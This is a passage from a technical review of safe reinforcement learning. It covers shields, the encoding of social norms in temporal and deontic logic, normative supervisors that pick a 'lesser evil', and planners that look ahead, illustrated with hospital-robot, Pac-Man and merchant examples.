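A shield also leaves an agent fewer actions to consider, which helps even when the agent doesn't explore. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned from recorded data without acting. Shielded methods did better with small datasets, and unshielded methods largely caught up as the datasets grew. Since there was no exploration to make safer, the shield helped by contributing knowledge about the environment that a small dataset did not contain.

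### When it makes no difference or slows learning down

A shield can't help learning much if it rarely blocks actions. In Carr and colleagues' experiment, when the agent had to escape from a faster robot, the shield often allowed every action, and when it did block one, another was usually just as good. With the shield, the share of episodes in which a random policy reached the exit rose from about 1% to 8%. The learning agent improved only slightly because the exit was still hard to find.

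An overly strict rule can reduce reward. In the rover task, movements were uncertain, and the shield sent the rover back to recharge whenever it might get too far from a station, so the rover sometimes needed several attempts to reach its destination. The preprint shows that with very short episodes, the shielded rover never got there. An unshielded rover risked running out of energy and, in many episodes, reached the goal in under 13 steps. The difference shrank as episodes got longer, since the shielded rover had more chances at a favourable run of movements.

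The drone in the wind similarly earned less reward when its shield allowed no risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also reports that shields that learn their own model can reduce reward in tasks where risky behaviour earns more.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests relaxing a probabilistic shield as the agent improves and tightening it when the agent starts taking more risks. This could give a trained agent more freedom, but the convergence argument covers only fixed shields.

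There is less evidence that agents learn more slowly because they lack experience of violations. None of these experiments isolates that effect. Isolating it would require giving two agents the same restrictions and letting only one of them also learn from recorded violations.

### How far the evidence reaches

When the shield has an exact model, the proof already guarantees zero violations, so observing none mainly confirms that the software works. The results on learning speed and reward are more informative, but they depend on the baseline, which in most of these experiments was an agent whose only safety mechanism was a penalty in its reward. The experiments by Carr and colleagues and the two-drone experiment mostly used the default settings of their learning algorithms. The results show that a correct shield is usually better than none, but not that it is better than another method with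 access to the same model.

Five runs are few for deep reinforcement learning, where results can vary widely between runs. Some newer papers use more runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) averages its results over ten runs, and the experiments with learned models repeated every configuration 100 times. This much repetition is practical because the tasks are small. A single laptop was enough for all the option-shielding experiments.

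The studies also aren't fully independent of one another. Könighofer is an author of the 2017 paper, the 2025 overview and the 2026 grid experiments, and Carr's co-authors include others who helped develop shields. These researchers know how to build a good shield, so a hospital's engineers might not get the same results at the first attempt. The 2025 overview describes the applications in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps.

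The large gains in learning speed may not carry over to social norms. In several of these tasks, a violation ended the episode, so obeying the rule also helped the agent earn its reward. But a delivery robot that interrupts a consultation can still complete its delivery, and going through the treatment room may even be quicker. A shield that keeps the robot out of the room protects the patient but doesn't help the robot find the pharmacy. Learning with such a shield is therefore likely to look more like *Seaquest*, where the shield enforced the rules but the agent learned no faster.

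## Can a social norm be written as a rule that a shield enforces?

A shield can protect a patient's privacy only if somebody has written the norm as a formula. One line of linear temporal logic (LTL) can express "never be in the treatment room during a consultation". But norms usually come in groups, with exceptions, priorities and definitions, and logicians disagree about whether LTL can represent them. LTL can describe behaviour that complies with many norms, but it cannot express what "ought" means and is poorly suited to norms about what to do after a violation.

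### The parts of a norm system

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) uses it to divide a norm system into regulative norms, constitutive norms and a way of settling conflicts between them.

Regulative norms oblige, forbid or permit something under a condition. Logicians write O(p | q) for "when q is true, p is obligatory", so O(lock | night) means that one must lock the door at night. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. A weak permission exists wherever no norm forbids the action. A strong permission must be stated explicitly and acts as an exception, like the one for urgent drugs at the treatment-room door. A robot can't violate either kind of permission, because it doesn't have to do what is permitted.

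Constitutive norms, or "counts as" rules, connect plain facts to social ones. In Neufeld's example, opening a certain file counts as violating a patient's privacy, and another norm forbids violating privacy. A program given only the prohibition and the fact that it opened the file cannot infer that it broke the norm.

When two norms conflict, the one with higher priority applies. Speeding is normally forbidden, but a higher-priority norm obliges a parent to speed when driving a dying child to the hospital.

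Classical logic suits such systems poorly because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. The best-known deontic logic, standard deontic logic, builds on classical logic and turns an obligation with an explicit exception into a contradiction. It also derives "you ought to post the letter or burn it" from "you ought to post the letter". Neufeld therefore uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. SPINdle, the theorem prover Neufeld uses to derive what follows from given facts and rules, handles thousands of rules in less than three seconds.

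### Why no LTL formula means "ought"

The obvious translation of "p is obligatory" into LTL is G p, which means "p is always true". *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) tests this translation on a fictional privacy act based on Australian law. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order. Anyone who collects it illegally can make up for it by destroying the information before looking at it. The act also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

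Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. This makes up for collecting the personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so it has still broken the rule on medical information.

The translation gets this wrong. In deontic logic, "p is permitted" means that the opposite of p is not obligatory, so if "obligatory" becomes "always", "permitted" must become "eventually". The exception for medical information then becomes "if the company eventually collects personal information, it eventually collects medical information". The company makes the "permission" true by breaking the first rule. The clause on making amends also fails. Its condition, that the company has violated a prohibition, becomes "the company never collects the information, and it is collecting it now". The clause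 never applies because this can't be true.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the argument defeats only this translation and leaves LTL itself untouched. Neufeld and colleagues agree in part, but they also prove that no other LTL operator could take the place of "obligatory". Suppose there were one, with two properties. It means "p is obligatory when q", so its negation means "p is not obligatory when q". And a norm's formula is true of exactly those courses of events that comply with the norm. The proof then takes three steps:

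1. Take a course of events that complies with some obligation. For example, the robot waits outside during every consultation. The formula for "waiting is obligatory during consultations" is then true.
2. The negation of this formula means that the robot need not wait. That is a permission, and nobody can violate a permission, so every course of events complies with it, including this one. The negation is therefore true as well.
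3. A formula and its negation are both true, which is impossible.

The proof assumes only that the robot can comply with at least one obligation. The contradiction arises because complying with a norm is different from the norm being true. "The robot must wait" and "the robot need not wait" cannot both be true, but a robot that waits complies with both.

### Describing compliant behaviour instead

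Neufeld and colleagues give up the first property and keep the second for obligations. The result is a compliance specification, an LTL formula that is true of exactly those sequences of events in which nobody violates the norm. For the obligation O(p | q), the formula is G(q → p), so the duty to stop at a red light becomes G(red → stop), "always, if the light is red, stop". The negation of this formula means that the driver runs a red light at some point, and leaves open whether the duty exists.

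A shield can enforce a social norm written as a rule if the norm is an obligation that applies at every moment while its condition is true. A duty to do something at some point needs a deadline before a shield can enforce it.

LTL has no exceptions or priorities of its own, so the designer has to write them into the condition. If the robot must wait outside during a consultation unless the doctor has called for a drug, the formula is

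G((consultation ∧ ¬called) → wait)

Priorities between norms can also be written into the rules. Suppose the robot must stand still when a visitor asks for directions but must move aside when a hospital bed approaches, and the second norm has priority. The first norm then becomes "if a visitor asks and no bed is approaching, stand still".

A designer can do this by hand for a few norms, but hardly for a traffic code. Neufeld and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm:

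1. List the facts that can be true or false in a state, and form every combination of them.
2. Give each combination to the theorem prover together with the norms, and ask which obligations follow.
3. If an obligation follows and the prover cannot show that it is fulfilled, add the combination to a list of bad ones.
4. Write a formula that says none of the bad combinations ever occurs.

Neufeld gives an example with two facts, whether the lights are on and whether the room is empty. When the room is empty, someone must save electricity, and having the lights off counts as saving it. The prover checks all four combinations of these facts and finds one that violates the norm, so the formula is G ¬(on ∧ empty). The formula no longer mentions electricity, which Neufeld counts as a drawback because readers can see what it rules out but not why.

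The number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, so ten facts give 1,024 combinations and 20 give 1,048,576. The time needed to check them all depends on the prover and the norms. As a rough guide, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured 16.6 milliseconds per decision in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, for a simulated robot arm with about a dozen rules in defeasible deontic logic. At that speed, ten facts would take 17 seconds, 20 nearly five hours, and 30 about 206 days.

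The designer can leave out facts that no norm refers to, and has to run the algorithm only once, before training. But if the hospital changes a norm, the designer has to run it again to compute a new shield.

### Norms about actions

The algorithm has trouble with norms about actions because the combinations describe only states. When a car is at a red light, the prover derives the duty to stop, but stopping is an action, so no list of state facts can show that the car is doing it. The algorithm therefore marks being at a red light as bad in itself. Under a ban on drinking while driving, however, the algorithm marks no driving state as bad, even though drinking in that state would be a violation.

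A second algorithm corrects this by adding each possible action to the facts and running the prover again. If an action fulfils every obligation in a state listed as bad, the algorithm removes the state from the list and makes the action mandatory there. If an action causes a violation in an unlisted state, the algorithm forbids the action there.

The formula still can't name the action, so it describes the change that the action brings about. Neufeld describes stopping as "driving now, not driving at the next step", and drinking as "sober now, not sober at the next step":

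G(red → (driving ∧ X ¬driving))

G(driving → ¬(sober ∧ X ¬sober))

The second formula works as intended. Read literally, the first is violated by a car that has already stopped at a red light, because "driving" is no longer true. The designer would have to move "driving" into the condition, so that the rule reads "if the light is red and the car is driving, it is not driving at the next step."

Some actions have no reliable effect that a formula could describe. Neufeld's example is a driver who must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the lane. Suppose the formula represents sounding the horn as "the other car is swerving now and not at the next step". Then a driver who sounds the horn breaks the rule if the other car keeps swerving, while a driver who does nothing follows it if the other car corrects its course on its own.

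This difficulty arises when the model labels only states. The formula for the water tank names the actions "open" and "close" directly. If a shielding method allows this, a designer can write "if the other car swerves, sound the horn" without describing the horn's effect.

### Translating a rule about queues

Suppose the hospital wants its robot to follow the norm "do not cut through a queue, unless there is an emergency". Three facts are enough for a first attempt: "line" (the people in front of the robot are queuing), "gap" (the robot is between two of them) and "emergency". The norm system has four rules:

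- If "line" and "gap" are true, this counts as cutting through.
- Otherwise, the robot is not cutting through.
- Cutting through is forbidden.
- An emergency suspends the prohibition.

The algorithm treats an obligation as unfulfilled unless the prover can show that it is fulfilled, so it needs the second rule. Without the second rule, the prover could not show that a robot in an empty lobby is not cutting through a queue, and all four combinations without an emergency would count as bad.

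With all four rules, the prover gives these results for the eight combinations:

| Combinations | Does the robot cut through? | Does the prohibition apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| line and gap, no emergency | yes | yes | bad |
| line and gap, emergency | yes | no | acceptable |
| the other three without an emergency | no | yes | acceptable |
| the other three with an emergency | no | no | acceptable |

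The compliance specification is therefore

G ¬(line ∧ gap ∧ ¬emergency)

The rule has to include the condition "no emergency". Neufeld and colleagues' general formula lists only the facts that are true in each bad combination, so here it would omit that condition and produce G ¬(line ∧ gap), which keeps the robot out of the gap even in an emergency.

The shield algorithm can now take the formula as input, but the formula doesn't quite match the norm. It becomes false if people start queuing around a robot that is standing still, even though the robot hasn't cut through the queue. It also becomes false if an emergency ends while the robot is halfway through a queue. A worst-case shield has to prevent both cases, so it would keep the robot away from every place where a queue might form. If queues can form anywhere in the lobby, the shield can't allow any action there.

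The designer could instead forbid the action of driving into the gap:

G((line ∧ ¬emergency) → ¬enter)

Under this version, the robot breaks the rule only through its own actions. However, a robot that entered the queue during an emergency could park there afterwards, so the hospital would need another rule about leaving.

Waldner and colleagues measured how much the interpretation of a rule can matter. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the rule is to stay out of the middle cell. They scored the same 400 runs under several readings of the rule. Under one fair reading, which counted only the position of the cube's centre while the cube was at rest, the arm kept the rule in 97.8% of runs. Under another, which allowed no part of the cube to touch the middle cell at any point along its path, the arm kept it in 65.5%.

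The robot must also be able to detect the facts in the formula. With a distance sensor, it can detect that it is between two people, but not whether they are queuing or chatting. It may be able to recognise an emergency only from someone's behaviour, unless the staff can send it a signal. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, tests this kind of recognition. It gives a model a first-person image and an ordinary task that does not mention the relevant social norm, such as waiting in queues, not interrupting people or staying out of private rooms. In some versions, the model also gets the general type of norm or the rule itself as a hint.

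Even when the formula is correct, a shield can fail to enforce it if the system detects facts wrongly. With exact positions from the simulator, the robot arm stayed out of forbidden cells in 93% of runs. When it relied on camera images and a learned model of how the cube moves, the rate fell to 64.7%. Adding a safety margin around the cube raised it to 88.7%.

### What to do after a violation

A robot's duty to leave quickly after bursting into a consultation is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after another norm has been broken. The original norm, that the robot must never be inside during a consultation, is the safety property G ¬(inside ∧ consultation), so once the robot breaks it, the formula stays false whether the robot leaves at once or stays for an hour.

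The designer might add a second formula, "if the robot is inside during a consultation, it is outside at the next step". But this formula only makes a difference in cases where the first is already false, so joining the two with "and" gives a formula equivalent to the first alone. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this holds in general for contrary-to-duty obligations.

They also examine a more lenient standard, weak compliance, which accepts a violation if the agent then fulfils the corresponding contrary-to-duty obligation. Under this standard, the original norm stops mattering as long as no other norm depends on it. The robot may enter any number of consultations, provided it always leaves at the next step.

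Philosophers know this problem from James Forrester's 1984 "gentle murder" puzzle: you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to murder gently. The demand for gentleness is redundant under full compliance, but gentle murder is acceptable under weak compliance.

Weak compliance, in which an agent makes up for breaking a norm, is sometimes the right standard. Under the privacy act in Governatori's example, destroying illegally collected information makes up for collecting it, so an LTL formula can be true both when the agent never collects the information and when it collects and then destroys it. Neufeld separates such compensation from cases like gentle murder (do not murder, but if you do, murder gently), where the agent should follow the second norm only when it can't keep the first. That requires ranking the outcomes, which an LTL formula can't do because it is only true or false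 of each one.

Ordering the obligations by time does not always help either. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) points to a version of the puzzle about dogs and warning signs. There ought to be no dog, and without a dog there ought to be no warning sign. These norms apply at the same moment, so neither comes first.

### Conflicts without a priority

Now suppose the hospital has not decided whether visitors or beds come first. When a visitor asks for directions, the robot must stand still, and when a bed approaches, it must not. If the designer translates each norm separately and joins the formulas, the result is

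G(visitor → still) ∧ G(bed → ¬still)

When a visitor and a bed arrive together, this rule is broken whatever the robot does. A worst-case shield must therefore prevent that situation. If visitors and beds can arrive at any time, the winning region is empty and the shield has no action it can allow.

The translation algorithm gives the opposite result for the same norms. Under the proof rules Neufeld sets out, the prover derives neither of two directly opposed obligations if neither has priority. The combination therefore doesn't count as bad, and the robot may take any action.

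The prover handles less direct conflicts differently. Neufeld's example is someone who is due at work and at their mother's birthday party at the same time. Neither obligation is the logical opposite of the other, so the prover derives both. Wherever the person goes, they fail to meet one obligation, and the combination counts as bad.

The designer's wording can therefore determine whether a dilemma leaves the agent free to do anything or places a demand on it that it cannot meet. Giving one norm priority removes the problem, but no algorithm can determine which norm should have it.

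### Who writes the norms?

In practice, engineers often write the norms. Alcaraz notes that people who want to use a norm-following system frequently have to do this themselves. It can be even harder to find the reasons that suspend a norm and the further reasons that restore it. For example, an emergency might suspend the rule about queues, but a clear corridor right next to the queue might restore it.

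Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that automatically extracts such reasons from past decisions by people or programs. It represents them as arguments that attack or support one another, so others can inspect the result. Separate advisers in the system represent different stakeholders, who may not agree. Alcaraz quotes the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that people can disagree about a decision without making a logical mistake. They may disagree about which rule applies or what it is for, and more data will not settle that.

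Other researchers have robots learn norms from the people around them. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a Pepper robot asks a human partner in each new setting which of its actions are obligatory or forbidden. It stores each answer with an interval representing its uncertainty. The first yes or no produces an interval of zero width, so the robot at first treats one person's opinion as certain.

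*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) starts from permissions and prohibitions for particular objects. A robot might learn that it may handle all of Blake's belongings except a favourite pencil. The robot checks a database of these permissions before it acts and uses them to infer general rules about ownership.

Both methods can learn unwritten norms, but the rules may keep changing as people give new answers. Each change would require translating the norms again and recomputing which actions the shield allows. This could happen during training, when the convergence argument requires the shield to stay fixed.

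Engineers who start from a written law still have to interpret it. Waldner and colleagues only discovered how many ways their rule about the middle cell could be read when they built the environment and tried to enforce the rule, which the drafter of a law would never do. They recommend that every rule come with the exact measurement its writers had in mind. For the queue, the hospital would then have to say whether the robot must not be in the gap or must not drive into it, and who can declare an emergency.

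## What should the filter do when every action breaks a norm?

Suppose the hospital robot has stopped outside the treatment room during a consultation, and a bed comes towards it down a corridor too narrow for both. The robot can only wait, which blocks the bed, or move through the door, which interrupts the consultation. The hospital has a norm against each, so the robot will break one either way.

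When every action breaks a norm, an ordinary shield allows none of them, because the state lies outside the winning region (the states from which the agent can always avoid a violation). The shield's rule gives no basis for choosing among the actions, since they all break it. A probabilistic shield that falls back on the safest action can't rank them either, because each has a violation probability of 1.

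A shield that looks ahead could keep the robot out of the corridor, but if beds can come at any time, it would have to keep the robot out permanently. The robot may also start in the corridor, or the shield's model may have left something out.

### A fallback, a looser rule or the least bad action

The simplest response is a fixed fallback, such as braking. It needs no computation, and the designer can test it beforehand. It is often sensible for physical dangers but less reliable for norms, because standing still can itself break one. Here, standing still blocks the bed. Similarly, an agent with a duty to help an injured person breaks that duty by doing nothing.

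The designer could instead loosen the rule until it allows some action, for example by dropping the ban on interrupting consultations. The robot could then make way for the bed, but it could also enter the room when no bed is coming. To apply the looser rule only in states where the strict one blocks every action, the designer has to find those states and write an exception for each kind.

The filter can keep all the norms in force and choose the action that violates them least severely. This requires a measure of severity, which a shield doesn't have.

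### How the normative supervisor works

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presented a filter with such a measure. At every step, it works as follows:

1. The agent passes its current state and its possible actions to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor translates the state into facts and combines them with the norms. The result is a theory in defeasible deontic logic.
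3. The theorem prover SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the actions that do not comply, and the agent takes the one it rates highest among the rest.
5. If no action complies, the supervisor scores all the possible actions and passes on those with the highest score, the "lesser evil". It also saves a report of the situation.

To score an action, the supervisor assumes that the action is obligatory and runs the prover again. Rules that forbid the action then count as defeated, and the others in force count as applied:

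score = rules applied − rules defeated

The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who had to settle conflicts between commands in the Vedas. He preferred the command that conflicted with the fewest others.

The supervisor resembles a pre-shield, except that it works out a new list of actions at each step. If the hospital changes a norm, the change takes effect at the next step, and nobody has to recompute a shield or retrain the agent.

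Neufeld and colleagues put the module in the control loop of an already trained agent, so their experiments mainly show how well it corrects a learned policy. It was not designed to make exploration safe. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) proposes also using it to supply penalties while an agent learns.

### Two norms of different priority

Suppose the hospital has decided that keeping the way clear for beds matters more than not interrupting consultations. The robot's theory then contains two facts, "bed" and "consultation", and two norms: do not wait if a bed is coming, and do not enter if a consultation is going on.

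The prover derives both "do not wait" and "do not enter", which leaves no compliant action because the robot can only wait or enter. The priority has no effect because it resolves only conflicts between direct opposites, and these two prohibitions would be compatible if the robot had a third action.

The supervisor therefore scores the two actions. The last column of the table adds a minor norm, "do not take laundry into treatment rooms", for a robot that happens to be carrying some:

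| Action | Score with two norms | Score with the laundry norm |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| enter | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

With two norms, the actions tie, and the robot takes whichever it rates higher. With the laundry norm added, the robot blocks the bed, because blocking it breaks one norm and entering breaks two. The score counts broken rules without weighting them by importance. It also depends on the wording, since a norm the designer wrote as two rules can count twice.

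The designer has to foresee the clash, but can then make the priority take effect by adding an explicit permission for the robot to enter if a bed is coming. This permission defeats the prohibition on entering during consultations, so "enter" becomes a compliant action in the case with two norms.

*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes a successor to the supervisor that also ranks values. It first keeps the actions with the fewest violations. If several remain and all break a norm, it compares the values that the broken norms promote. In the paper's example, a passenger asks a taxi to drive east to a hotel during a hurricane, while the shelter lies to the west. The best actions tie on the number of violations, but safety ranks above duty, so the taxi drives west. For the robot, such a ranking would break the tie in favour of the bed. It would not help in the laundry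 case, because counting violations has already eliminated "enter".

Over 100 test episodes, the filter reduced violations of the duty to head for safety from about seven per episode to none. It also reduced the share of episodes in which the taxi delivered its passenger from 98% to 55%, partly because the taxi spent so long waiting in a safe place that the episode ran out.

### Pac-Man without ghosts on the menu

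Neufeld and colleagues tested the original supervisor on a "vegan" version of the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which a norm forbids eating ghosts. Pac-Man has to collect 97 food pellets in a maze of 20 by 11 cells while two ghosts move at random. The player gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, but loses 1 point for each step and 500 for running into a ghost, which also ends the game. The maze also contains two power pellets. Eating one makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. The norm therefore lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

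Further rules connect the norm to Pac-Man's moves. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could reach the cell to the north in the same step. This reading is cautious, since the ghost may well go elsewhere.

The agents learned with Q-learning and without the norm. A "hungry" agent could tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and learned to hunt them, while a "safe" agent could not and learned to avoid all ghosts. The first tests ran for 100 games per setting. The group later repeated them with 1,000 games per setting and added an agent that moved at random:

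| Agent | Games | Won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no supervisor | 100 | 87% | 1,504 | 1.70 |
| Hungry, with supervisor | 100 | 92% | 1,212 | 0 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 1,000 | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Hungry, with supervisor | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Safe, no supervisor | 1,000 | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| Safe, with supervisor | 1,000 | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |
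| Random, no supervisor | 1,000 | 0% | −445 | 0.014 |
| Random, with supervisor | 1,000 | 0% | −449 | 0.003 |

The hungry agent ate almost no ghosts and so lost nearly all the points they were worth, but it won about as often as before. It appeared to comply fully in the first 100 games, but it ate 43 ghosts in the longer series, so 100 games were too few to judge compliance.

The random agent's behavior is the closest to exploration. It ate 14 ghosts in 1,000 games without the supervisor and 3 with it. The filter evidently works on random actions too, but the numbers are small, presumably because a random Pac-Man rarely survives long enough to eat a power pellet and then catch a ghost.

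According to the supervisor's reports, almost every remaining violation happened when Pac-Man was in a narrow passage with a scared ghost closing in from each side. Stopping did not help, because a ghost might walk into Pac-Man. Once in 2,000 games, a single ghost trapped it in a dead end. The group proved that no other forced violations are possible in vegan Pac-Man. Where three or more directions are open, two ghosts cannot block them all.

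A "vegetarian" version, which protected only the blue ghost, had a different problem. Pac-Man and the blue ghost could reach a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost became scared only then, after Pac-Man had committed to a move that no rule forbade. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm against entering four risky spots, and violations fell from one in 100 games to none. But the longer series had no violations even without the extra norm, so it is hard to say how much the norm contributed.

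Extra norms of this kind can also make an agent fail at its task. When the group forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets, it ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. When they closed off larger areas around those cells, it lost every game, because some of the food lay inside. Part of the problem was that Pac-Man had learned its policy without these norms, so it kept rating a blocked direction highest. When the supervisor removed that move, the next best was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man stood still until a ghost caught it. An agent that explores with a fixed filter in place can learn a way around such obstacles, which is a good reason to use the filter during training.

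Another test let Pac-Man eat any ghost for the rest of the game once it had eaten one. It committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. The group suggests that the later, permitted ghosts increased the reward for hunting, so the agent learned to get into situations where it couldn't avoid a violation. That explanation implies that the agent was still learning while the supervisor filtered its actions, at least in this test. But the effect may not be real, because chance could easily produce the difference between these 55 violations and the 43 ghosts that the ordinary vegan agent ate.

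The supervisor can also handle contrary-to-duty obligations. The group added a norm modeled on the gentle murder paradox: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. When they returned to a trap from one of the reports, the supervisor now recommended only stopping, because stopping broke just one norm and moving would have broken both.

### The merchant and the bandits

In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues compared the supervisor with norms translated into LTL. They built a small game in which a merchant crosses a forest to a market, collecting wood and ore on the way. Bandits attack in some areas. The merchant can end an attack by fighting or handing over its goods, but running away always fails in the version they used. The merchant earns reward for collecting goods and again for delivering them, so the highest-reward policy is to collect everything and fight.

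One set of norms required the merchant to be environmentally friendly. It forbade deforestation, which included picking up wood, with an exception that let a merchant with no wood take one piece. The LTL rule and the supervisor led to the same route and the same single piece of wood. They still agreed when the definition of deforestation was widened to include cutting down a tree. On a different map, though, the LTL rule could ban harmless moves, because it described cutting as "at a tree now, at some wood next", which is also true of a merchant who walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lies.

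The other set of norms required the merchant to be a pacifist. It had to stay out of dangerous areas, but if it was in one, it had to negotiate by handing over its goods. On this map, the merchant had to cross one dangerous area to leave home. Later it could choose between a second, more profitable dangerous area and a safe detour.

| Rule | What the merchant does |
|---|---|
| LTL, full compliance | never leaves home |
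| LTL, weak compliance | goes through both dangerous areas |
| Supervisor | crosses the area it cannot avoid, negotiates, then takes the safe route |

Full compliance means never being in danger, which rules out the journey. Weak compliance drops the ban on danger and keeps only the duty to negotiate, so the merchant can take the profitable route. This is the looser rule from the corridor, and it lifts the ban in both places although only one of them required it. The supervisor applied the ban wherever the merchant could obey it and the duty to negotiate where it could not.

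The comparison is limited because Neufeld and colleagues did not run the LTL rules as shields. The software they planned to use was still under development, so they picked the best compliant routes by hand. The experiment therefore compares what the two kinds of rule require on one map without chance events. It doesn't show how a shielded agent would have learned.

### One step at a time

The supervisor can handle the pacifist's norms because it judges each situation separately, but for the same reason it cannot keep an agent from entering situations where every action breaks a norm. It lets Pac-Man enter a passage that two scared ghosts are about to close, because no move breaks the norm at that moment. A worst-case shield would count the trap as a violation and work backwards from it. It would keep Pac-Man out of the passage, and perhaps away from the power pellets entirely, since there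 may be no safe way to use them if the ghosts move in the worst possible way.

A shield computed in advance is quick to consult but fixed, while the supervisor has to call its prover before every action. In vegan Pac-Man, this took about 1 millisecond on average on a laptop, and about 46 milliseconds when the supervisor had to find a lesser evil. The theory rarely contained more than 50 rules. A larger set of norms would take longer, which could be a problem for a robot that has to react quickly.

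A designer can write some foresight into the norms by hand, as with the norm against the risky spots. A filter that plans several steps ahead, and still ranks violations when it cannot avoid them, is more reliable.

### Policy fixes

Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a planner of this kind for agents that must obey a new norm after training. They write the norms, the environment and the agent's ratings in answer set programming (ASP), a language in which a programmer states what a solution must satisfy and a solver finds one. A "weak constraint" is a condition that a solution may break for a stated penalty.

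The planner looks for a "policy fix", a changed course of action for the next k steps. Each violation has a penalty, and the planner rates a plan by its worst case:

worst case = the largest total penalty that any course of events could bring

One part of the program proposes plans, and another checks each plan against everything the environment might do. The planner picks the plan whose worst-case norm violation is smallest. If several plans tie, it picks the one closest to the agent's own ranking of its actions. This keeps the agent as close to its learned policy as the norms permit, measured by ratings rather than by the number of changed decisions. The planner can plan again after every step. Planning to the end of the task would be safer, but it is too hard to do in real time.

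Penalties can express priorities that the supervisor's count ignores. If blocking a bed carries a penalty of 10 and any other violation a penalty of 1, the total is 10 for waiting in the corridor and 2 for entering with the laundry, so the robot makes way for the bed. If the planner looks far enough ahead, the robot may reach a side corridor before the bed arrives. Somebody still has to choose the penalties. Adam and Eiter also cite *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) as evidence that ASP can handle contrary-to-duty obligations.

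According to Adam and Eiter, the supervisor amounts to their method with k = 1. Their experiments can therefore give an idea of what looking further ahead adds. In a game called Gardener, an agent crosses a grid of 100 by 100 cells and must not trample plants or frogs, which it had never learned to avoid. They also used the vegan norm in two Pac-Man mazes, with 1,000 games per setting. These are the average numbers of plants and animals killed, or ghosts eaten, when the planner considered everything within five cells of the agent:

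| Task | No fix | k = 1 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener, 1,000 plants | 11.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Gardener, 250 plants and 250 frogs | 6.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Pac-Man, two ghosts | 1.65 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pac-Man, larger maze with four ghosts | 2.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

In Gardener, planning six steps ahead left roughly half as many violations as planning one step ahead. In the smaller Pac-Man maze, one step was already enough. In the larger maze, longer plans also helped Pac-Man survive, raising its win rate from 78% to 88%.

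Planning ahead is slow when the surroundings are unpredictable. With frogs on the grid, the average time per step rose from 0.4 seconds at k = 1 to 6.5 seconds at k = 6, which also needed almost a minute to start up. With plants, which don't move, the same increase in k added only about 0.15 seconds per step. These experiments used a variant that weighs violations against reward, so that the agent wouldn't get stuck when every plan involved a violation.

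A third experiment used a network router that stores copies of data for later requests. One norm forbade it to keep low-priority news for more than 10 time steps, and another forbade it to delete high-priority government data within 20 time steps. Over five scenarios, fixes with k = 3 cut violations of the first norm from 5,290 to 370, and of the second from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in the scenario with the most high-priority requests. The router could hold only 18 items, and so much protected data arrived that it had to break the norm, because planning further ahead could not have made room.

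Adam and Eiter present policy fixes as a stopgap until someone trains a new policy that takes the norm into account. A fix needs a ranking of the agent's actions and a model of the environment that the solver can search. Adam and Eiter later co-wrote a sequel for neural networks, *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025). Lopez-Miguel describes the method as a way to bring rules into a neural policy through reinforcement learning from demonstrations, where the agent also learns from examples of the behaviour it should show. This training changes the policy itself, whereas a policy fix overrides the agent's choices without changing how it rates actions.

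## Is it better to block violations or to punish them?

Instead of blocking violations with a filter, a designer can charge the agent a penalty for each one or limit their expected cost. The table compares the three approaches on violations during training, behaviour once the filter is gone, and the ability to express difficult norms:

| | Blocking | Penalties | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
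| Violations during training | none, if the model is correct | the agent learns from them | the agent learns from them |
| Behaviour without a filter | violations may return | the agent has learned to avoid most of them | the agent has learned to stay near the limit |
| Exceptions | the designer writes them into the rule | a permission cancels the penalty | the designer leaves them out of the count |
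| Duties after a violation | lost in a single LTL rule | each duty has its own penalty | each duty needs its own cost |

Blocking clearly works better than punishing during training but worse once the filter is removed, as Carr and colleagues found when they suddenly switched off a shield. For difficult norms, it is harder to tell which works better because the answer depends on how the designer sets the penalties.

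### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose the hospital robot gains 6 units of reward each time it takes a shortcut through an occupied treatment room. Raising the penalty for intruding from 1 to 5 doesn't change the best policy, which is to intrude every time, because the robot still gains 1 unit per intrusion. If the penalty is 7, it loses 1 unit per intrusion, so the best policy is to go round.

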